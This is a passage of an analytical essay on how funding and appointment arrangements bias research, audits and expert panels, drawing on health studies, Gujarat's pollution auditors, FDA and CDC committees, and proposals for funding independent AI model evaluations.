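Two smaller bodies of research concern hazards directly. *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 59 laboratory experiments that exposed people to the kind of radiation mobile phones emit. The experiments measured outcomes such as brain activity, hormone levels and cognitive test performance, and the review recorded whether each experiment reported at least one statistically significant effect.

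| Source of funding | Experiments | At least one significant effect | Authors interpreted the results as showing an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 12 | 4 (33%) | 1 |
| Public agencies or charities | 11 | 9 (82%) | 5 |
| Mixed, including industry | 14 | 10 (71%) | 8 |
| Not reported | 22 | 17 (77%) | 14 |

Four of the 12 industry-funded experiments found an effect (odds of 0.5), compared with nine of the 11 that had public or charitable funding (odds of 4.5). The odds ratio for industry funding relative to public or charitable funding is therefore 0.11. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.78, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is very uncertain.

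This doesn't show that mobile phones are harmful. An experiment that tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and the experiments with public or charitable funding reported a median of ten outcomes. The industry-funded experiments reported a median of 17.5, so they had more chances of a false alarm, but they still reported fewer effects. Huss and colleagues also say they cannot tell which kind of funding gives the most accurate answer. For example, public agencies and charities might tend to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, who would overestimate the effects.

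*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, published by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero in 1998, analysed 106 reviews of research on whether passive smoking is harmful. Thirty-nine concluded that it was not, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those. After adjusting for review quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that such ties multiplied the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion by 88 (confidence interval 16 to 477).

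An effect that large probably reflects the tobacco industry of that time more than sponsors in general. Barnes and Bero also counted authors' affiliations, and an industry may seek out people who already agree with it, so the money may not have changed anyone's mind. The literature would be slanted either way. In a later Cochrane review, *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (2019), Hansen, Lundh and colleagues could not say whether authors' financial conflicts affect the results of systematic reviews, but they still suggested that readers preferably use reviews whose authors have no such conflicts.

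### Are sponsored studies better, or just different?

These figures could all be accurate without showing bias. Companies have money and experience, so their trials may be better run. They also have good reason not to spend millions on a drug that looks likely to fail. If sponsors test more promising products, at a later stage, their results should be more favourable even if everyone involved is honest.

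Lundh and colleagues compared sponsored and other studies on the standard checks for bias, such as how a trial assigned patients to treatments and how many patients dropped out. They found no difference on most of these checks, and sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. So careless trials don't seem to be why sponsored studies reach different findings. The standard checks cover how well a study answers its question, so a sponsor can choose an easy question and still pass them.

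It is hard to tell whether sponsorship itself makes findings more favourable. *Randomised trials in context* reports that an analysis of 546 registered drug trials by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl found favourable outcomes in 85% of industry-sponsored trials, 72% of those with non-profit sponsors and 50% of those with government sponsors. But the industry trials tended to be at a later stage, when more is known about whether a drug works, and Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* notes that this might explain the difference.

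Different funders often test exactly the same drugs against each other. Oostrom used this overlap to compare a drug's results when its manufacturer was involved with its results against the same competitors when the manufacturer was not. Her data covered the available double-blind trials of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved, a gain of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. The result held when she looked only at trials run after approval, and when she accounted for dose, trial length, and the patients' age, sex and initial illness.

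She also found that the defender is partly right, because companies do test more effective drugs and pick weaker comparison drugs. Simple comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored trials therefore mix the effects of these choices with the effect of sponsorship. But a sponsorship effect remains when the drugs are the same. It was smaller among trials registered in advance, which fits her view that selective publication causes most of it. Her method can't rule out differences in trial design that the records don't show, and psychiatric drugs may be unusual.

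The objection applies more strongly to the mobile phone evidence, because the industry-funded experiments did differ from the others. Their median exposure was 180 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for experiments with public or charitable funding. Only a third of the industry-funded experiments placed the antenna next to the ear, and none used cognitive tests. Huss and colleagues adjusted for exposure, type of outcome, study design, quality and number of outcomes, and the result barely changed. However, with so few studies they could adjust for only one factor at a time, so a combination of differences might still explain some of the gap. Experiments with mixed funding had the highest quality overall, which suggests that industry money can support good work when combined with other funding.

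### What is known about AI developers

There is little evidence on whether sponsorship changes the findings of AI safety tests. To measure the effect as Oostrom did, researchers would need many cases in which a developer and an outsider ran the same test on the same version of a model. Such cases are hard to find because unreleased models change from week to week and outsiders often get a different configuration. For example, UK AISI and OpenAI reported on different versions of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

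*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 248 later sources, most of them entirely by outsiders. It covers seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of the people who label data. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers said such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

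This fits two of the routes described above, the choice of question and non-publication. It does not show that developers' scores are too favourable, because Reuel and colleagues compared what each side reported on, not whether their results agreed. They also left out joint evaluations by testers such as METR and UK AISI, because dangers like biological weapons were outside their scope. Some co-authors had contributed to models or evaluations in the sample, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

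Even with better data, the direction of any effect would be hard to predict. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective. An AI developer wants high scores on coding and mathematics but may want low scores on a test that would trigger expensive safeguards, and the same underlying ability can raise both scores. Leicht argued that an alarming result can also serve as advertising.

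Tests that developers run on each other's models are one possible source of evidence. Brundage and colleagues count the reciprocal assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic among the field's recent positive developments. These assessments come closer to the antagonistic comparisons that are rare in medicine, because each company had a commercial reason to find faults in its rival's models, though it also had a reason to be lenient, since the rival was testing its models too.

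## Who chooses the tester and how the money is routed

The party that pays for a test need not be the one that decides whether the tester gets more work. When a judge appoints an expert witness and makes the parties pay, for example, neither party controls whether the expert works again. A developer that hires an evaluator directly does both, and most of the pressure on the evaluator comes from the developer's control over the next contract.

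### What leniency is worth

Suppose future work for a developer is worth $2 million to an evaluator, and the evaluator thinks it has a 90% chance of renewal after a lenient report and a 50% chance after a harsh one. The expected value of future work is then $1.8 million after a lenient report and $1 million after a harsh one, so leniency is worth $0.8 million. An evaluator that believes these odds has this incentive even if nobody offers a bribe or makes a threat.

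A penalty can offset this gain, but only if someone discovers the leniency. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a penalty of *P* costs a lenient evaluator 0.05 × *P* on average. For honesty to pay, *P* must exceed $0.8 million ÷ 0.05, or $16 million, which is eight times the value of the work. In general:

penalty needed > value of future work × (chance of renewal if lenient − chance if harsh) ÷ chance of discovery

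A small evaluator couldn't pay $16 million. If losing $3 million would bankrupt it, threatening a larger fine adds no deterrence, and the chance of discovery has to be above 27% for any fine to deter it. Checking more often is therefore usually more practical than raising the fine. At a 20% chance of discovery, the necessary fine falls to $4 million, and at 50% to $1.6 million.

Random assignment changes a different part of the formula. Suppose an outside body draws the evaluator for each job at random from a list of five approved firms. Each firm has a 20% chance of getting the developer's next job, whether its last report was lenient or harsh. The difference between the two chances is zero, so a firm gains nothing from leniency and even a small penalty is enough to deter it. This holds even if the developer pays the whole bill.

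Choosing the evaluator at random works only if the developer has no other way to reward or punish it. If the developer can veto names on the list, an evaluator's chance of being chosen can again depend on what it reports. Random selection also doesn't prevent the developer from offering the evaluator consulting work or a later job.

The calculation also treats evaluators as if they cared only about money, which is unfair to most of them. And it leaves out reputation, which could encourage leniency if that attracts other developers, or accuracy if that attracts clients who need outsiders to believe the result.

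### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried this kind of reform in a real market, in a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the experiment hired and paid private firms to do it. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

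In practice, hardly anyone checked the reports, so the chance of discovery was very low, even though the penalty was heavy. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but an audit with all the required measurements cost an estimated 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

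The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these private audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 233 plants came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Central payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
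3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

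Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
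| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap by which auditors' readings fell short of the colleges', in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, probably because much lower figures would have attracted more attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

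In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the new rules did not just attract more honest firms, and that the false reports came mainly from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms.

Plants also responded to the new rules by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. This is a large reduction because readings varied so much between plants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fifth of a standard deviation was more than the legal limit.

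Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's pattern of penalties, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest auditor. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure warning or disconnection of their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit.

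The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on false reports. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in pollution runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits of the reform at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive".

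### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform worked, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. A plant can still choose a lenient auditor if assignment isn't random, even when a central pool pays the fee. An auditor who faces no back-checks can take a higher fee and still invent readings, or accept a side payment from the plant.

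Two findings hint at the effects of separate parts of the new rules. When auditors working under these rules began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution levels they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those reported under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else might have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a back-check at another of their plants, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too.

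The experiment doesn't separate the two questions at the start of this section either. Money raised for the study funded the central pool, so the plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors at the same time. A levy on the plants might have worked just as well, since no plant could have withheld it from a particular auditor, but nobody tested that.

Applying the result to AI takes more guesswork. The colleges could repeat an auditor's reading with the same standard equipment at the same outlet. AI evaluators have no comparable instrument, and METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how far results can differ without any dishonesty. For a back-check, a second team would need to run a random part of the tests on the same saved version of the model, with the same tools and a similar amount of effort. A disagreement might still mean only that one team was better at prompting. That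 would make bonuses for accuracy risky, since they might reward evaluators for using their checkers' methods.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. They also recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Both measures would make poor auditing more likely to be discovered, though less directly than repeating a random fifth of the measurements.

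Gujarat's regulator also had powers that few AI overseers have. It could close a plant that submitted no audit and cut off its water and electricity, yet about 30% of the plants submitted none in a given year. A frontier AI developer can usually refuse a randomly assigned evaluator it dislikes.

### Rating agencies and Enron's auditor

Gujarat's old system was normal by international standards. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

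Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often chooses and pays the agency. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as the formula predicts. In 2008, rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront. A borrower could then no longer withhold the current fee over a disappointing rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency.

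Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions in consulting fees from it. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. This is only one case, so we can't tell from it how often auditors ignore fraud to keep a client.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body that could investigate and fine them. Three former chairmen of the SEC also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but that proposal failed. The reform made misconduct by auditors more likely to be discovered and raised the penalty for it, but companies still chose their own auditors.

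### Four arrangements for AI

AI developers and their critics have put forward several ways to pay for outside testing. Two are in use and two are proposals.

| Arrangement | Whose money | Who controls the tester's next job |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer, as at OpenAI | The developer's | The developer |
| Donations, as at METR | Mostly private donors' | Donors control the budget, developers the access |
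| AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | Several developers' | The fund |
| Compulsory insurance (proposed) | The developer's, through premiums | The insurer |

### OpenAI's offer to pay every assessor

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors because it believes the field needs to be well funded and sustainable, though some assessors decline the money on principle.

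There is a good case for developers paying for testing. Testing needs scarce experts and a lot of computing, and a developer can pay for it faster than a foundation can process a grant application. Payment also lets small groups without wealthy donors take part. Because every tester gets the offer, a fee doesn't single out a favoured one. OpenAI also promises not to tie payment to the result, which rules out the crudest form of pressure.

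But that promise covers the current job, and the $0.8 million in the calculation came entirely from the next one. OpenAI chooses whom to invite, and it has not promised to invite a critical assessor back. A developer could reduce the problem without changing who pays by signing a multi-year contract before the first result is in. The evaluator would then earn the same whether its report was harsh or lenient, at least until the last year of the contract.

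### METR's refusal of fees

METR can turn down developers' fees because it has other supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It used to be less strict. In an undated forum post (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*), elizabethbarnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes sense because many employees own shares in their company and stand to lose if an evaluation delays a release.

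The best case for this model is that no developer can cut METR's budget. METR argues in *Why donate?* that a wide range of donors keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy. If one donor leaves over an unwelcome finding, the others remain. METR can also study questions that no company would pay it to answer.

The main weakness of unpaid testing is that the tester still depends on the developer for access. If METR values working on a developer's next model as much as the commercial evaluator values its $2 million contract, and both expect leniency to improve their chances of being invited back by the same amount, then METR has an equally strong incentive to be lenient, even though no money changes hands. The concessions METR made in its Frontier Risk Report are consistent with such an incentive.

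Koivula and Tlaie also consider donations too unpredictable and too small to fund the amount of testing that governments and the public now want. A few well-known organisations may attract plenty of donors, but a new evaluator with an unfashionable speciality probably won't.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund instead. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in 2025, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

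The fund, rather than the developers, would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need good security and a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems, and could assess the same developer only for a set period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

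This proposal comes closest to removing developers' power to withhold the money they provide for testing. Developers would still pay, which seems fair since they create the need for testing, but a developer that disliked a report couldn't stop the tester who wrote it from getting the next job. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US government and the motor industry, is a precedent outside AI.

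The main weakness is that the fund would depend on its contributors' money. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million a year into a voluntary fund, and one threatens to leave after a harsh report. No single evaluator would lose its contract, but the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and its managers might start to prefer evaluators that write milder reports. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should bring the founding members together and supply the first money, which would make the fund especially vulnerable to this pressure in its early years. A compulsory levy would remove the threat to leave, but it would require a law.

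The experiment in Gujarat supports only part of the plan, because Koivula and Tlaie would have the fund pick the assessors rather than draw them at random, and they don't propose routine back-checks. A pooled fund without back-checks would remove one reason for evaluators to be lenient but would do little to catch poor work. Koivula and Tlaie also say that assessors must have sufficient access, but a fund cannot compel a developer to give it.

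### Compulsory insurance

Some bills would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers against safety requirements. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to these bills because developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs. It proposes that the law instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would have its own capital at stake when it judged the risk.

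This could reverse the incentive. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing harm that leads to a $500 million claim. The insurer's expected cost is $10 million a year. If the insurer accepts a lenient assessment that puts the chance at 1%, and sets the premium to match, it will lose $5 million a year on average, whereas the evaluator in the earlier calculation gained $0.8 million by being lenient. The insurer therefore has a reason to hire demanding testers and to charge careful developers less.

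*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 in Philadelphia, where closely packed wooden houses often burned down. The company paid for damage, encouraged people to build in brick, and spread knowledge of fire prevention. Trout and Dattani have a stake in the idea, since both work at the AI Underwriting Company.

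But fires were common enough in Philadelphia for an insurer to learn which houses burned. Nobody has comparable records of disasters caused by frontier AI, so no insurer could confidently estimate the 2% in the example. Insurers can also misjudge a risk for years before a claim arrives, and in the meantime a developer can shop around for the one that asks the fewest questions.

Many insurers don't want to cover AI-related damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. This suggests that a law requiring insurance might come into force before insurers were willing to sell enough of it. However, those policies cover businesses in general, so a frontier developer might still find some cover.

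AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which a regulator could require as a condition of a developer's licence. Investors put up money that a separate legal entity holds as collateral, and the developer pays them a regular return, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happens, the collateral is used to cover losses. These bonds could raise more capital than insurers would risk alone, but someone has to define the catastrophe in advance, and investors would still need a tester they trusted to tell them how likely it was.

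Insurance gives the weakest incentive to test for the largest disasters. An insurer with a policy limit of $500 million loses the same amount whether the harm is $500 million or $500 billion, so it has little financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish between the two. Many frontier evaluations, such as those for biological weapons, concern harms at the upper end of that range.

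## Advisory committees and technical panels

A pooled fund or an insurer still needs people to decide which tests to run and what the results mean. Other industries give the first job to advisory committees and the second to technical panels. To find out whether a new AI system could help someone make a biological weapon, the committee might pick SecureBio to run the tests and insist that it get twenty business days instead of four. The panel would then read SecureBio's results alongside the developer's own and judge how serious the danger was.

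A good committee makes it harder for a sponsor to choose an easy question or stop testing early, and a good panel makes it harder to interpret the results too favorably. However, the panel can't make up for evidence that someone else has already left out.

A group's title doesn't reliably show whether it does the work of an advisory committee or a technical panel. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has "advisory committees" on drugs, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has one on vaccines. Both agencies may reject their committees' advice, but the members also weigh evidence and vote on it, as a technical panel does.

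### The rules that matter

The same six rules affect both kinds of group, though not always in the same way.

| Rule | Advisory committee | Technical panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses members | Controls what gets studied in future | Can change the conclusion by changing the people |
| Balance of views | Should include those affected, because choosing questions involves values | Should cover the relevant disciplines and the main scientific disagreements |
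| Conflicts of interest | Members with a stake can speak for it openly if others outnumber them | Members with a stake should normally not vote, unless a waiver lets them |
| Voting or consensus | A majority can settle a budget or a choice of evaluator | A vote shows how divided the experts were; a consensus text may hide it |
| Minority opinions | Show which studies some members wanted and did not get | Show which inference is in dispute |
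| Duty to answer | The sponsor must explain why it refused a study | The decision-maker must explain why it departed from the conclusion |

A waiver lets someone with a conflict of interest take part, usually because the group needs that person's expertise. Excluding everyone with a conflict might leave too few experts, as it might with auditors of frontier AI, but a panel that granted waivers freely would lose the independence it was set up to provide. One compromise is to let experts with conflicts answer questions but not vote.

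The choice between voting and consensus can also affect how easily a sponsor can influence a panel. Suppose five of nine experts think that a model has crossed a danger threshold and four disagree. A vote would record that split, but a panel that must reach consensus has to keep talking until the four give way or everyone settles on a vague phrase such as "the evidence is mixed". One member loyal to the developer can hold out for the vague phrase, whereas under majority rule the developer would need five. A bare vote can also mislead, since some members may have voted on the evidence and others on whether they wanted the model released. Publishing the vote with each side's reasons solves most of these problems and takes little work. The European Food Safety Authority's standing scientific panels, for example, decide by majority and record minority positions.

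A duty to explain publicly any departure from a group's advice is easy to overlook, but without it a developer or minister can ignore the advice in silence, and the group's independence doesn't protect anyone. A duty to follow the advice would give the decision to the advisers, whose authority to make it the public could reasonably question. Requiring only an explanation leaves the decision with someone the public can hold to account.

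### The tobacco industry's two research programmes

Oversight can fail even when all six rules work well, if the sponsor can bypass the group. In January 1954, American cigarette makers took out newspaper advertisements promising to pay for research into smoking and health, with a board of scientists who had no interest in the industry to advise on it. The body they set up later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Outside experts on its scientific advisory board assessed researchers' grant applications, so on paper the companies' only role was to provide the money.

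The Council also made grants in which its advisory board had no say. Internal documents from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994), show that lawyers for the major cigarette firms ran a "special projects" division within the Council in the 1970s and 1980s. The division funded scores of scientists and research organisations whose work might help defend the industry in court. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) analysed the same company's papers and related documents. It concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects, contrary to what the industry had told the public about its review process.

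Nothing here shows that the board's members were dishonest or that the research they approved was bad. Good grants may have made the arrangement more useful to the companies, because the board's reputation lent credibility to everything that came out under the Council's name. Better rules on members' conflicts of interest wouldn't have helped, since the special projects never went to the board.

An AI developer could do something similar without lawyers or secrecy. It could give an independent board $20 million for safety research and still choose on its own who tests each new model before release. Readers might then assume that the release tests are independent, when only the grants are. To prevent this, a committee needs authority over all the studies its sponsor pays for on the subject, or at least a public list of the ones it did not approve.

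It is hard to say how common this is. The European Environment Agency notes that industry examples may dominate the record partly because internal documents happened to expose them. Few sponsors have had their files opened as thoroughly as the tobacco companies, so the record is weak evidence of what the others did.

### Drug advisers with ties to one company or several

When the FDA is unsure about a drug, it can ask one of its advisory committees, made up largely of academic doctors and scientists, to discuss the evidence in public and vote. Many members have done paid work for drug companies. The FDA may exclude them, or let them take part if it decides it needs their expertise enough.

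*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the reported financial interests of 1,379 committee members with their votes. According to a press release from The Milbank Quarterly (2016), the data covered 15 years, about 380 meetings and almost 16,000 votes. Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's sponsor were more likely to vote in the sponsor's favour. This tendency was stronger among members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no such bias.

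One possible explanation for this is that an adviser with five industry clients, despite having more industry money than an adviser with one, can lose a client and still have income from the other four. Voting against the drug may also please a rival company. Similar reasoning supports the proposed rule that no single client should supply a large share of an AI auditor's revenue. Another possible explanation is that a doctor who works with only one company may have chosen it because she already believed in its drug, in which case the money didn't change her vote. Voting records can't fully separate these explanations.

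Later evidence is less clear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, a study of FDA advisory committees, found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow measure of a conflict. With a broader measure the link reversed, and members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than conflicts did. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports on research that found conflicts had little practical effect on vote outcomes.

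Ties to a sponsor can bias individual committee members and still have only a small effect on the committee's decisions. Suppose each of 11 members is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, so the chance of a majority for approval is 50%. If a tie to the sponsor raises one member's chance of voting yes to 60%, it changes the result only when the other ten split five to five, which happens about a quarter of the time. The chance of approval rises by only 2.5 percentage points. With three such members, it reaches 57%. The effect could be larger when members influence each other, since a respected expert who speaks early may sway several votes besides her own.

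Panel members' conflicts of interest matter when votes are close. In December 2011, FDA advisers voted 15 to 11 that the benefits of birth control pills containing the hormone drospirenone, such as Bayer's Yaz and Yasmin, outweighed their risks. Journalists later reported that at least four of the 15 had ties to companies that made or licensed the pills. Without those four, the vote would have been a tie. The FDA had kept Sidney Wolfe, a doctor at the consumer group Public Citizen, from voting because he had already advised women not to take Yaz. *Red Tape Tightrope* (2014), a law review article on the FDA's conflict rules, cites the episode in discussing the case for tighter rules.

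Wolfe's case is awkward for anyone writing rules of this kind. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* separates financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", its term for being too convinced of one answer to judge the matter openly. Both can distort a vote, but a register of payments reveals only financial conflicts. Excluding everyone who has already taken a public position would also exclude many of the people who know the subject best. It seems more sensible to balance strong opinions by seating people who disagree, and to treat payments from the assessed company as a reason for a member not to vote.

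### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

Governments, as well as the company under assessment, can put pressure on a committee. On 9 June 2025, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026), US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices and replaced them. Since 1964, US vaccine policy had gone through this committee first.

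The committee's advice has unusual legal weight. According to its charter notice in the Federal Register (2026), the CDC's director reviews each recommendation and decides whether to adopt it. Health plans must then cover the vaccines in the adopted recommendations, and a federal programme that buys vaccines for children uses a list that the committee draws up. The members do not depend on the government for their living, as the budget in the notice for the pay and travel of up to 19 people is $42,750 a year, or about $2,250 each. The government's power over them comes from the health secretary's selection of every member, for overlapping terms of up to four years. Only about a quarter of the seats fall vacant in a typical year, which normally prevents one secretary from choosing the whole committee at once, but overlapping terms offer no protection if the secretary can dismiss all the members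 at once.

Kennedy presented the dismissals as a defence of independence. *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) quotes him calling the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". The drug committees show that concern about industry ties is legitimate in principle. But concern about particular members' payments would ordinarily call for examining those members individually and perhaps excluding some from particular votes. Removing all 17 members gave one official control over the whole committee.

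The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees that advise the US government to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and for their functions. On 16 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2026) held that the new committee probably broke that rule. Judge Brian Murphy wrote that, even on a generous reading, only six of its fifteen members at the time appeared to have any meaningful experience in vaccines. He accepted that the others might be experts in fields such as heart disease in children or transplant surgery, but found that a committee on vaccines had to be balanced among people who knew about vaccines.

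The court also looked at how Kennedy had chosen the members. The usual process took about two years and involved a broad call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's took less than four months, and he announced his first appointments two days after the dismissals. Murphy treated the shortcuts as strong evidence of a breach, even if the procedures were not binding.

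Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees and suspended the new committee's votes, including those to downgrade the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. The government has appealed only against the block on the appointees. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some of the appeal judges expressed doubts about the order at a hearing on 6 October. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why the law allowed or justified this remedy. *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026) quotes a more basic objection from Retsef Levi, one of the appointees, who does not see how a judge is qualified to assess the members' qualifications. The outlet's publisher has tried to join the lawsuit. Murphy in effect answered that he was holding the government to the qualifications in its own charter.

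As of October 2026, the appeal is undecided and the committee cannot work. It last met in December 2025, has cancelled two meetings since the ruling, and will probably cancel a third, planned for 21 to 23 October. The CDC has opened nominations for new members, but Kennedy has not seated any, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. The same article reports that the FDA approved a new type of flu vaccine in August for people aged 50 and over, but most private insurers don't have to pay for it because the committee hasn't recommended it.

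On balance, the law gave the committee some protection, but the ruling came nine months after the dismissals. The new members voted on national policy in the meantime, and the ruling left the country without a working committee. In *Congress Must Protect the CDC From Politics*, Romanik proposes that Congress allow a health secretary to remove members only for cause, meaning for a stated reason such as misconduct, and require the secretary to explain publicly any departure from the committee's advice. Protection from dismissal would have prevented this case. It would also make it harder to remove a committee that an industry had captured, so it works best together with fixed terms and a public record of members' interests.

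A government that set up an AI safety committee could face the same temptation. A minister who wanted a model released quickly might dismiss members who kept asking for more tests and cite their past work for a developer as the reason.

### Two verdicts on glyphosate

In 2015, two public bodies assessed glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, and disagreed about whether it causes cancer. In March, 17 experts convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November, the European Food Safety Authority and experts from the EU's member states concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

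| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can it cause cancer at some level of exposure? | The same question, and then how much people can safely take in |
| Evidence | Published research and public government reports | The published research, plus confidential studies from the manufacturers |
| Product | Glyphosate, and the weedkillers that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
| Cancer in people | Limited evidence, for non-Hodgkin lymphoma | Very limited evidence |
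| Cancer in animals | Sufficient evidence | No convincing evidence |
| Damage to DNA | Strong evidence | Unlikely |

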